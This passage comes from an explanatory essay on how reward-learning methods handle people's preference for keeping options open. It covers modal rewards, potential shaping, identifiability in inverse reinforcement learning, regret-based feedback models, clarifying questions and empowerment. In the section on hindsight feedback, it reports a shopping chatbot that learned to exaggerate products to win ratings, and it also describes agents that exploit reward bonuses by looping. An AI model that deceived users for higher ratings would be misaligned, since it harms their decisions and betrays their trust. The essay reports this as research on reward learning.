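The preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects. This shows that players used what they knew about the world to guess which objects would be useful, as both explanations require. Telling players that they have one attempt left would be a better test. The certain combination would then yield 1 discovery and the other an average of only 0.6, so a player who still preferred the object with many uses must want something besides discoveries.

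Field data rarely include a situation in which an option stays open but can no longer be useful. They show how much people will give up in wages or pay in taxes to keep options open, and sometimes, as with the call-centre applicants, that most people will pay nothing. To learn why the others pay, researchers would also need to record what people expected. In the Dutch survey, for example, researchers could have asked car owners how often they thought they would need the train and what they would do without it. They could then have checked whether those who expected never to need it would still pay to keep the line for themselves.

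## What a learned reward function can represent and identify

Reward-learning algorithms usually learn from people's choices or comparisons without data on their expectations, which the Dutch survey also lacked. An example with two routes to the same room shows what can go wrong and which extra data would help.

### Two routes to one room

A person wants to reach room G, which is worth 10 to them. A path on the left leads only to G. They can instead pay 1 to enter a hall with doors to G and to room H, which is worth 6. The person pays to enter the hall and then goes to G, ending up with 9 instead of the 10 they would have had from taking the left path.

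Intrinsic option value could explain this. If having both doors open is worth more than 1 to the person, the hall is the better route even when they are certain to choose G.

They may also think that G could be closed. If they give this a probability of *q*, the left path is worth 10(1 − *q*) on average, because they get nothing if G is closed. The hall is worth 10(1 − *q*) + 6*q* − 1, because they can go to H instead. The hall is better when 6*q* is more than 1, which means they believe the chance of closure is above 1 in 6. A smaller chance can also explain the choice if they place some intrinsic value on keeping options open. For example, a 10% chance of closure adds 0.6 to the hall's value, and an intrinsic value of 0.5 brings the total gain to 1.1, which is more than the 1 point lost by taking the hall.

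Suppose Nora assigns a value of 2 to having both doors and is sure that G is open. Omar doesn't value options for their own sake, but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that G is closed. Nora prefers the hall by 2 − 1 = 1, and Omar prefers it by 6 × ⅓ − 1 = 1. They make the same choices, but a guide who knew that G was open should take Nora through the hall and Omar along the left path.

### Fitting a reward to the choice

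Nora and Omar each choose between the routes many times, with occasional lapses, and take the hall 73% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this means the hall route's total reward is 1 higher than the left route's. An algorithm given the penalty for taking the hall and the value of each room starts with 10 for the left route and 9 for the hall route, so it has to add a bonus of about 2 to the hall to match their choices. Nora does feel this bonus. For Omar, the 2 is the value of having H to fall back on, which the algorithm represents as a liking for the hall.

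Now builders wall off H. The hall no longer offers Nora a choice or Omar a fallback, so both of them usually go left. But an agent trained on the learned reward still counts 10 − 1 + 2 = 11 for the hall route and 10 for the left, so it gives up 1 to walk through a hall that leads only to G. This is wrong for Nora as well as for Omar, because the algorithm attached the bonus to the hall when what she liked was having two doors.

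A designer could prevent this by allowing rewards only for outcomes and known costs. Both routes end in G, so no values for G and H can make the hall route better, and the model predicts that people will choose it only 27% of the time. It has to treat any hall choices beyond that share as errors. If the algorithm also estimates how error-prone people are, the best fit is someone who chooses at random, because 50% is the closest this model can get to 73%. If the data also included other choices by the same person, the algorithm would give those slightly less weight. The resulting agent would go left, which suits Omar if G is open but ignores what Nora wants.

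Including the doors in each state's description would help, as with the diner's menu. But if H was open every time anyone chose, a bonus for the hall and a bonus for two open doors fit the data equally well. To distinguish them, the algorithm also needs choices people made when H was closed.

### Preferences about what is possible

An ordinary reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) depends on the state *s* and the action *a*. In their work on Markovian rewards, Skalse and Abate define a modal reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *τ*), which also depends on the transition function *τ*. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after every action in every state, so a modal reward can depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. Nora's preference is modal because her reward for entering the hall is 2 higher if *τ* allows her to reach both G and H from there.

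To compare the two kinds of reward, Skalse and Abate look at how they rank policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a reward function ranks policies by the total reward they earn on average. They use three definitions:

- A modal reward and an ordinary one are *contingently equivalent* in an environment if they rank all policies the same way there.
- They are *robustly equivalent* if they rank all policies the same way in every environment with the same states and actions.
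- A modal reward is *vacuous* if some ordinary reward gives the same ranking as it does in every environment, so that its dependence on *τ* makes no real difference.

They prove that, in any single environment, every modal reward has a contingently equivalent ordinary reward. But no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to a modal reward unless the modal reward is vacuous.

The first part holds because *τ* never changes in a single environment, so *R*(*s*, *a*, *τ*) depends only on the state and the action and is already an ordinary reward. While both doors are open, for example, a bonus of 2 for the hall captures Nora's preference exactly. The second part follows from the definition of "vacuous", since a modal reward is vacuous when an ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that any particular preference is beyond what ordinary rewards can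 represent. Applying it to a preference requires showing that the preference isn't vacuous.

Nora ranks the hall route above the left path when both doors are open, but below it when H is walled off. Each route passes through the same states and actions in both environments, so any ordinary reward gives it the same total in both. No ordinary reward can therefore produce both rankings.

Omar doesn't need a modal reward. Rewards of 10 for G, 6 for H and −1 for the hall rank his routes correctly in every environment, as long as the calculation uses his estimate of the probability that G is closed. If that estimate rises above 1 in 6, the hall becomes the better route without any change in the rewards. Instrumental option value depends on what may happen, which the transition function already describes. Intrinsic option value, however, has to be in the reward function, and an ordinary reward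 function has no general way to include it.

A designer could write a different ordinary reward for each environment. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, while much of the point of reinforcement learning is to train agents in environments nobody has fully described. For the instruction about returning to the start, the designer would have to list every state from which return is possible.

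The theorem also assumes a fixed set of states. If the state records whether H is open, "hall with H open" and "hall with H closed" are different states, and an ordinary reward can differ between them. This works in the example because a single door determines whether someone can still reach H. In a larger building, this may depend on keys, lifts and doors several floors away, and the designer would have to work out the consequences of each combination.

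Skalse and Abate sketch another solution but haven't tested it. The agent separately learns how well it could perform certain other tasks, and its reward depends on those estimates. In the hall, the agent would learn how reliably it could reach each room, and would receive the bonus only if it could reach both. After builders walled off H, the agent's estimate for H would fall with experience, and the bonus would disappear. Most reward-learning algorithms fit an ordinary reward function, so they start from the wrong model of someone like Nora.

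### A bonus that cancels out

Nora keeps her bonus because having had the choice makes the whole trip better for her. Vera gains 2 when the two doors become available, but loses 2 when she walks through one and gives up the other. Her total for the hall route is −1 + 2 − 2 + 10 = 9, so she prefers the left path by 1, just as she would if she didn't care about having options.

Vera's feelings are an example of what reinforcement learning researchers call potential shaping. Each state *s* gets a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and final states get zero. The reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s*′ then changes by

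γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the changes along a path from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. A completed path ends at a potential of zero, so the total for every path from the same start changes by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀). For Vera, the hall has a potential of 2 and everything else has zero. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves the converse. If two reward functions give totals that differ by the same constant on every path from a given start, they differ only by potential shaping and by changes to moves that can't be reached from there.

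Designers use shaping to speed up training by rewarding an agent for progress. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping never changes which policy is best, while any other kind of added bonus can in some environments. They traced some well-known bugs to bonuses without this form. The hall bonus of 2 could cause such a bug. If an agent can step back out to the entrance, it loses 1 and gains 2 each time it goes in again, so without discounting, circling forever earns more than going to G. Under Vera's version, the agent would lose the 2 each time it left, so every circle would reduce its total reward by 1.

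Vera's bonus cancels, so nobody can detect it from her choices between complete routes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each common kind of data leaves undetermined. Even unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete routes cannot rule out potential shaping, provided all starting states have the same potential. Comparisons of route fragments can rule it out. For example, a fragment that ends in the hall is worth −1 + 2 = 1 to Vera, so she should prefer it to one in which she waits at the entrance and gains nothing.

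In theory, comparisons of fragments determine the reward for every possible move if data is unlimited, raters' errors follow the formula exactly, and raters add up only what happens in each fragment. Experiments with human raters cast doubt on the last condition. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that comparisons can also fail to detect a constant added to every step, which can change the best policy when tasks vary in length.

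The gain and loss have to cancel exactly. If losing a door lowers Vera's reward by 3 instead of 2, the hall route is worth 8 to her, and an observer can infer only the net loss of 1 from her choices. The observer could equally conclude that entering the hall has a reward of −2. Discounting also prevents exact cancellation. If each step reduces the value of later rewards by 10%, a gain of 2 on entering and a loss of 2 on leaving add up to 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The shaping formula removes this difference by multiplying the gain by γ as well.

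### What one environment leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked how much of the reward an observer could recover with perfect knowledge of the behaviour. They model a person who takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, there are *nk* rewards to find. The observer knows how often the person takes each action in each state, but the frequencies in each state add up to 1, so they supply only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one number per state undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can choose any value for being in each state and still find a reward function that produces the same behaviour.

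The example has four unknown rewards: for going left, entering the hall, taking G from the hall and taking H from the hall. The observer has only two choice frequencies, one at the entrance and one in the hall. If the observer adds 2 to the reward for entering the hall and subtracts 2 from both rewards for leaving it, the new rewards fit the person's behaviour just as well. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a broader class of problems, including those with continuous states and actions. With a fixed starting distribution and fixed transition probabilities, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes on paths that people never take.

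This analysis assumes that the observer knows what people believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work alongside a branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. Choices alone aren't enough to identify people's rewards, beliefs and discount factors all at once, so economists often assume that beliefs match the true probabilities. If G has never closed, that assumption sets Omar's *q* to zero, and his caution looks like a liking for the hall.

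Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably care about little besides winning the game while serving. By setting the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, economists could estimate how players thought the direction of a serve would affect their chances. Likewise, if we knew that Omar cared only about the rooms and the cost, his 73% would imply that he gives G a one-in-three chance of being closed. If we made the same calculation for Nora, we would wrongly infer that she fears G might be closed.

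The standard model of imperfect choice adds an option value of its own. In that model, the value of a state is

*V*(*s*) = λ log Σ exp[*Q*(*s*, *a*)/λ],

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a*, including what follows, and λ is the amount of randomness in the person's choices. A state with *n* equally good actions is worth λ log *n* more than a state with only one of them. This is empowerment's logarithm of the number of actions again, although nobody put a liking for options into the reward.

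Rawat and Rust explain that economists attribute this extra value to passing tastes that the person knows about and the observer can't see, while machine learning researchers treat it as a direct preference for varying one's actions. Both interpretations use the same formula, much as a single ranking of menus could reflect either uncertain tastes or a love of long menus.

With enough randomness, this built-in value can explain why the person enters the hall, without any bonus. If λ is 4, the two doors together are worth about 11.25, and the extra 1.25 exceeds the penalty for entering. But the model then predicts that the person will take H on 27% of their visits. If they always take G, this explanation fails, just as Ahn and Sarver's explanation fails if the diner never orders the dish the diner paid to keep.

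Researchers have to add an assumption to arrive at a single reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the usual one, which fixes the reward of a reference action in each state. It adds that some quantities are the same under every reward function that fits the choices, so researchers can estimate them without the assumption.

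Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction that assumes readers get zero utility from giving up on a story. Zero is a natural reference point, but assuming it could hide option-loss aversion. If a reader feels a loss of 2 on abandoning a story, the model sets that loss to zero and makes reading on look more enjoyable by 2. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption can be wrong even when the model fits people's behaviour perfectly, and the error may appear only when someone uses the model to predict what people will do after a change.

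### Watching people in more than one environment

Potential shaping stays harmless in a new building if the bonus depends on which states the agent moves between. Many algorithms attach rewards to actions instead. Suppose one of them has added 2 to the action "go right", which used to lead to the hall, and subtracted 2 from the actions that leave the hall. In the new building, going right carries a penalty of 1 and leads straight to G. The agent gains the 2 but skips the hall, where the 2 would have been subtracted, so it values that route at 11 and prefers it to the path on the left, which has no penalty.

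Errors in a learned reward can also go undetected when outcomes are random. Suppose a lift stops at either of two floors with equal odds. An algorithm that learns from demonstrations could overestimate the reward for one floor by 5 and underestimate the other by 5. These errors cancel on average, so the model still correctly predicts how people use the lift. But if the lift in a new building always stops at the overestimated floor, an agent using the learned reward will overvalue taking the lift by 5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards can depend on the next state, demonstrations from one environment place essentially no limit on how wrong the learned reward can be for actions whose results have changed.

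Some methods learn a reward that depends on the training environment. Rawat and Rust cite generative adversarial imitation learning, which rewards an agent for behaviour that a classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrations. In 2018, Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which is designed to keep only the part of the reward that carries over to other environments. It does this by estimating a potential separately and then discarding it. They compared the two methods on a simulated four-legged ant. When two of its legs were disabled, the ant trained by imitation failed completely, but the ant trained on the newer method's reward learned to crawl. The newer method's guarantee requires that the environment be deterministic and that the reward depend only on the state.

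The algorithm would keep a fixed bonus for being in the hall as part of the lasting reward, because that bonus meets the condition on rewards. Discarding a potential therefore removes a bonus like Vera's, but it doesn't make Nora's disappear when builders wall off H.

Observing the same person in several environments provides more information about their reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify it, up to an added constant, if they differ sufficiently in where actions lead or in how much the person discounts the future. It is also possible that no single reward function fits the behaviour in both.

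The second outcome could reveal a modal preference. Nora takes the hall 73% of the time when both doors are open and 27% of the time when H is walled off. To match those rates, the hall route would need a lead of 1 in the first case and a deficit of 1 in the second, and no ordinary reward can provide both. An algorithm that pooled equal numbers of choices from the two cases would learn a bonus of about 1 and predict 50% for both. A researcher who compared those predictions with Nora's choices would see that the model was wrong. But Omar's choices would produce the same failure if the researcher assumed he knew that G was open, so the failure alone can't distinguish a modal preference from a mistaken belief.

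Other researchers have studied which environments to use for learning a reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that a learner that can choose where every action leads can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, and that the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether a set of environments is enough to identify the reward, and conditions under which an agent can act well in a new environment even if the reward remains uncertain. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward learned in two environments transfers better the more the environments differ, with the difference measured using the angle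 between what each can reveal about the reward.

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to choose the environments carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that first observes an expert in every available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment likely to reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

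Villin and colleagues assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions. If those features don't include which doors are open, the algorithm can't learn Nora's preference from any set of environments. They show that their guarantees still hold when the model of the expert is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour under the assumed reward. If the assumed reward counts only rooms and costs, Nora falls short by 1 whenever she takes the hall.

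### Telling Nora from Omar

The most useful changes affect Nora and Omar differently. The table shows how much each of them prefers the hall to the left path, and a negative number means they prefer the left path. The last column gives the same figure for an agent with a fixed hall bonus of 2.

| Situation | Nora | Omar | Agent with the hall bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rooms as described | 1 | 1 | 1 |
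| H walled off | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| H worth 9 instead of 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| G guaranteed to stay open | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Walling off H shows that the fixed bonus is wrong, but doesn't distinguish Nora from Omar. Making H more attractive distinguishes them only if Nora's pleasure in having a second door doesn't depend on where it leads. She might well care more about a good alternative than a poor one, in which case her preference for the hall would rise along with Omar's.

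A guarantee that G will stay open works better because it removes Omar's only reason to pay. But he has to believe it, and participants in experiments sometimes doubt what researchers tell them. An experimenter could also promise anyone who finds G closed the full 10 it was worth. Omar would then have no reason to enter the hall, even if he still doubted that G would be open.

If a guarantee isn't possible, the experimenter can ask people how likely they think it is that G will be closed. Someone who says 10% has a reason to pay 0.6 for the hall, so if they pay 1, another motive must account for at least 0.4. This calculation depends on the stated belief being accurate, and some people in Coutts and Toussaert's pilot misjudged even their own later choices.

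Someone who still takes the hall under the guarantee is not necessarily like Nora. They may be unsure whether they will still prefer G when they reach the doors, and a guarantee about G doesn't remove that uncertainty. They may also enjoy making the choice themselves, since the left path gives them nothing to choose. The experimenter can control for this enjoyment, as in the test with an added lottery, by offering a choice on both routes. Here, that means adding a room K, also worth 10, and letting people reach both G and K by either route.

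An algorithm can use this evidence only if its model can represent the preference or belief behind it. Nora's bonus of 2 depends on having both doors open, so the state needs to record which doors are open. For Omar, the algorithm should leave the reward unchanged and infer that he believes there is a one-in-three chance that G is closed. An agent acting for him could then use better information about G than he has, and take the left path whenever it knows that G is open.

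## What studies of human feedback show

When people compare fragments of a route, they seem to consider both what happens in each fragment and where it leaves the agent. Their answers can therefore include the value of the options still open at the end.

### Where a clip leaves the agent

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step it takes. In one clip it takes two steps towards its destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Most people would surely prefer the first clip, but the van loses 2 points in both, so the usual model of comparisons predicts that raters will split evenly.

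In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the researchers proposed that raters instead judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best available behaviour, which they call regret. When every action has a certain result,

regret = *V*\*(start) − [rewards in the clip + *V*\*(end)],

where *V*\* is the total reward that the best behaviour would collect from a given state onwards. The clip that heads for the destination has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the van wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With a difference of 4, the logistic formula predicts that a rater will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

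The researchers compared the two models using a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and an ordinary move lost 1 or 2, depending on the road surface. Participants learned the game by playing it with the points described as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

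The regret-based feedback model predicted these answers better than the model that counts only collected rewards. Its average error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the other model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret-based model gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, and the other model roughly 54%, so both left much unexplained. Better evidence comes from two groups of pairs, those in which the clips' collected rewards differed by exactly 1 point and those in which they differed by exactly 2. Within each group, people tended to prefer the clip that had improved the van's position more, with correlations of at least 0.3.

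The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. Both models learned rewards that led to near-perfect driving when trained on all the comparisons, but the regret-based model did so more often with about 18 to 90 comparisons.

The game didn't test whether people value flexibility. Every move had a predictable result and participants knew what everything was worth, so a spare route had no instrumental value. But if raters consider where a clip ends, the instrumental value of keeping options open can affect their answers whenever the future is uncertain.

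Omar, for example, doesn't value options for their own sake but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that room G is closed. He compares two one-step clips, one in which the agent starts down the left path and one in which it loses 1 by entering the hall. He expects the agent to earn 6.67 on average after the left step and 8.67 after entering the hall, because from the hall it could fall back on room H. He therefore prefers the hall clip by 8.67 − 1 − 6.67 = 1 and picks it 73% of the time. An algorithm that assumes he counts only the rewards inside each clip will infer that stepping into the hall earns 1 more than stepping left, when it actually earns 1 less. The difference of 2 is again the value of the fallback.

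### Mistaking a judgement for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studied how much harm this error does. If raters follow the regret-based model, the algorithm learns each action's advantage. An action's advantage is the value of taking it and then behaving as well as possible, minus the value of the best action available. The best action in any state therefore has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. For Omar, entering the hall has an advantage of 0 and going left has an advantage of −1.

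An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still behaves optimally in the same environment. It can never earn more than 0, and it earns 0 by taking the best action every time. It also learns faster than it would from the true rewards, because each action's advantage already includes the action's consequences.

Learned advantages contain errors, however, which can add up over a loop of actions. If any loop has a positive total, an agent that treats the advantages as rewards does best to repeat it forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs with artificial preferences, comparing agents that treated the advantages as rewards with agents that simply took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, 73 of them in the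 predicted direction. The problem shrank when the training clips could continue past the end of the task with zero reward, which pulled the highest advantage in each state closer to 0.

Option value also causes a problem when the environment changes. If the building's owner guarantees that G will stay open, the learned advantages still favour the hall, just as a fixed hall bonus would. A designer could avoid this by using the regret-based model to recover the underlying rewards and recalculating the best route, but would need to know what Omar believed when he compared the clips.

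### Changing the question

Which model raters follow depends on more than their natural tendencies. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to push people towards one model or the other in the same delivery game. They showed some people each clip's collected reward or its regret, taught others to calculate these numbers, and asked others a differently worded question.

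| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved answers towards collected reward? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes | Not significantly |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to count only collected rewards, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage judgements of regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. The decision-making question may have changed little because answers to the neutral question were already close to the regret-based model. People trained to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than people trained to add up rewards, so fatigue may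 explain why their training did not carry over to a new game.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, to get them to consider the van's luck as well as its decisions. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which does not depend on luck.

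The evidence for these smaller effects is fairly weak. The tests compared individual answers instead of people, and in a group of nine or ten, a few unusual participants could have a large influence. The researchers also told everyone what each outcome was worth, so the results show how people turn known rewards into comparisons but leave open whether people would add their own preference for flexibility.

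The two wordings might still distinguish Omar from Nora, who puts a value of 2 on having both doors open. When asked which clip has better immediate outcomes, Omar should pick the left path, because the hall's immediate value to him is −1 and any benefit comes later. Nora should pick the hall if she enjoys having the doors as soon as she enters, because its immediate value to her is then 2 − 1 = 1. If the question is about good decisions, both should pick the hall. This would work only with raters who can ignore the future when asked about immediate outcomes, and the wording had a small effect in the experiment.

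Raters may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes went against their own judgement to teach it a norm. A rater might favour an assistant that leaves choices open because that seems polite or proper, even if they don't want those choices themselves.

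### Guessing or asking

Language-model developers usually ask raters to compare single replies, then train the model as if nothing came after the reply. Knox and colleagues point out that this is reasonable if raters have considered the rest of the conversation, because the score is then an advantage. If raters judge the reply only on its own content, they will underrate clarifying questions.

A clarifying question keeps several interpretations open until the user says which one is right. Suppose 60% of people who ask about "football" mean one sport and 40% mean another. A correct interpretation is worth 1 to the user, and an extra turn of conversation subtracts 0.1. Guessing the more common meaning then yields 0.6 on average, while asking first yields 0.9. The difference of 0.3 is entirely instrumental, as it was for the forest owner who waited for news.

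Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters who see only one turn prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a clarifying question. They based their training labels on one further exchange, in which a simulated user answers the question and the model replies. The question gets credit only if the final answer is the one that user wanted. When a question and a direct answer do equally well, the labels favor the direct answer, so they reward keeping interpretations open only when it improves the final answer.

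The researchers tested three small language models on 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The scores below range from 0 to 100. A model scores well if it finds the answers different users expect without adding wrong ones.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.4 | 24.8 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
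| Always asks, trained on scores for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on later turns added between 5 and 7 points, while training on single replies added at most 2.4 and lowered one model's score. However, the later-turn labels used the correct answers for each simulated user, while the single-reply scores came from a general-purpose reward model. Some of the improvement may come from that extra information rather than from the longer conversations.

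The models also had trouble judging when to ask. When a version of Llama 2 could either ask or answer, its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random while asking equally often. It did better at answering directly when its own direct answer to a clear question was correct, doing so 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choice.

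*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer conversations. Its method scores a possible reply by simulating ways the conversation might continue and averaging the results. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies a program, but the program also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks about the user's requirements. A language model rated the first reply more helpful, but the second scored much higher when later turns were simulated.

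The researchers then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the one trained on later turns raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. It also asked more unnecessary questions, and some participants complained that it requested information they had already given. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

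Part of this may come from how Wu and colleagues defined a good conversation. Their score rewards success at the task, penalises length, and includes a separate rating for how interactive the conversation was. A model could therefore earn reward for asking a question even if the answer made no difference. This resembles valuing open options for their own sake, but the researchers added that value to the score without any rater having expressed it.

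The people who preferred the new assistant may have done so because they got better documents or because they enjoyed being consulted. An experimenter could separate these motives by having users first give the assistant their requirements on a form. The assistant would ask about those requirements again half the time, but would write the same document either way. Users who still preferred the version that asked would be showing that they value choice autonomy, since the question gave the assistant no useful information.

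### Feedback after the consequences

Simulated later turns stop when the conversation ends, but many consequences come afterwards. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper might need a television with a particular resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three models has it. The shopper gets 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable one, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $800 when a $600 model would do gets 0.75.

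The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase showed whether the product was suitable. Language models acted as the raters during training. Afterwards, 200 people used one chatbot or the other, rated it, learned how their purchase turned out, and rated it again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
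|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretting the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first chatbot had learned to make products sound better than they were. Users liked it just as much as the other until they found out. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight removes the incentive to exaggerate because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. The same reasoning applies to claims about flexibility. If raters give credit for options they expect to have later, a chatbot can earn a higher rating by telling them they can easily change their minds, even if they can't.

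Raters with hindsight can also undervalue a real option. Suppose G is closed one time in three, and a rater sees how both of Omar's routes turn out before comparing them. When G is open, the left path yields 10 and the hall yields 9. When G is closed, the left path yields 0 and the hall yields 5. The hall is better by 1 on average. But under the logistic formula, the rater prefers the hall 27% of the time when G is open and 99% of the time when it is closed, or 51% overall. An algorithm that pools these comparisons would rate the two routes almost equally. The fallback usually went unused and seemed like a waste of 1 point, and the comparisons don't show how much it helped the rest of the time. The algorithm would get the right answer if it learned the value of each outcome first and then took the average.

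The shopping study avoids this problem by leaving out such options. A person who buys nothing keeps their money and might find a better television elsewhere, but the researchers fixed the value of buying nothing at 0. They also gave participants their requirements, so participants had no uncertainty about their own tastes.

### Writing option value into the objective

Some researchers give an agent a reason to keep people's options open without trying to learn whether people want this. They use empowerment, which measures how much someone's actions can affect what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add it to the agent's reward:

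*R* = *R*(original) + *c* × (the human's empowerment),

where the original reward covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets how much empowerment counts. The agent doesn't need to know what the person is trying to do.

In one experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and an agent could move the blocks. The experiment compared an empowering agent, which tried to keep every direction open, with an agent that tried to infer the person's destination. With the person trapped in the centre and only two possible destinations, the inferring agent succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the true destination was missing from its list, it succeeded in only 55% of trials. It sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted to reach, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the agent no further clues.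 The empowering agent always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps because keeping every direction open took longer than clearing the right one.

Exact empowerment is difficult to calculate in larger problems, so Du and colleagues also used an easier-to-compute measure of how varied the possible outcomes were. An assistant trained on this measure learned to steady a simulated lunar lander while real people steered it, and they landed it successfully more often.

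*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect empowerment to help. Over a long enough horizon, a version of empowerment sets a lower limit on a quantity based on the person's expected reward, so increasing empowerment raises the minimum for how well they can do. The proof assumes that every pattern of rewards across the possible states is equally likely, which means the person is no more likely to want one state than another.

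In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest computer code. They reasoned that programmers have little influence over the future while typing something predictable, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop at a real decision. To find that point, they used another language model to estimate the probability of each successive piece of text in a program that a person wrote. Suppose the pieces have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 30%, and the researchers set the threshold for their combined probability at 50%. The first three have a combined probability of 77%, and the fourth lowers it to 23%, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

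In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but the programmers accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer characters after accepting them. With a simulated programmer, it raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

The programmers may have liked being left to make the important decisions, or they may just have liked suggestions that were usually right. The method also treats unpredictable choices as important ones, but a variable's name can be hard to predict and matter very little, and a predictable line can contain a mistaken assumption. And a person may want to make a choice that anyone could predict. An assistant trained this way would order dish A for a diner who always has it, even if the diner wanted to order it themselves.

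### Options nobody wants

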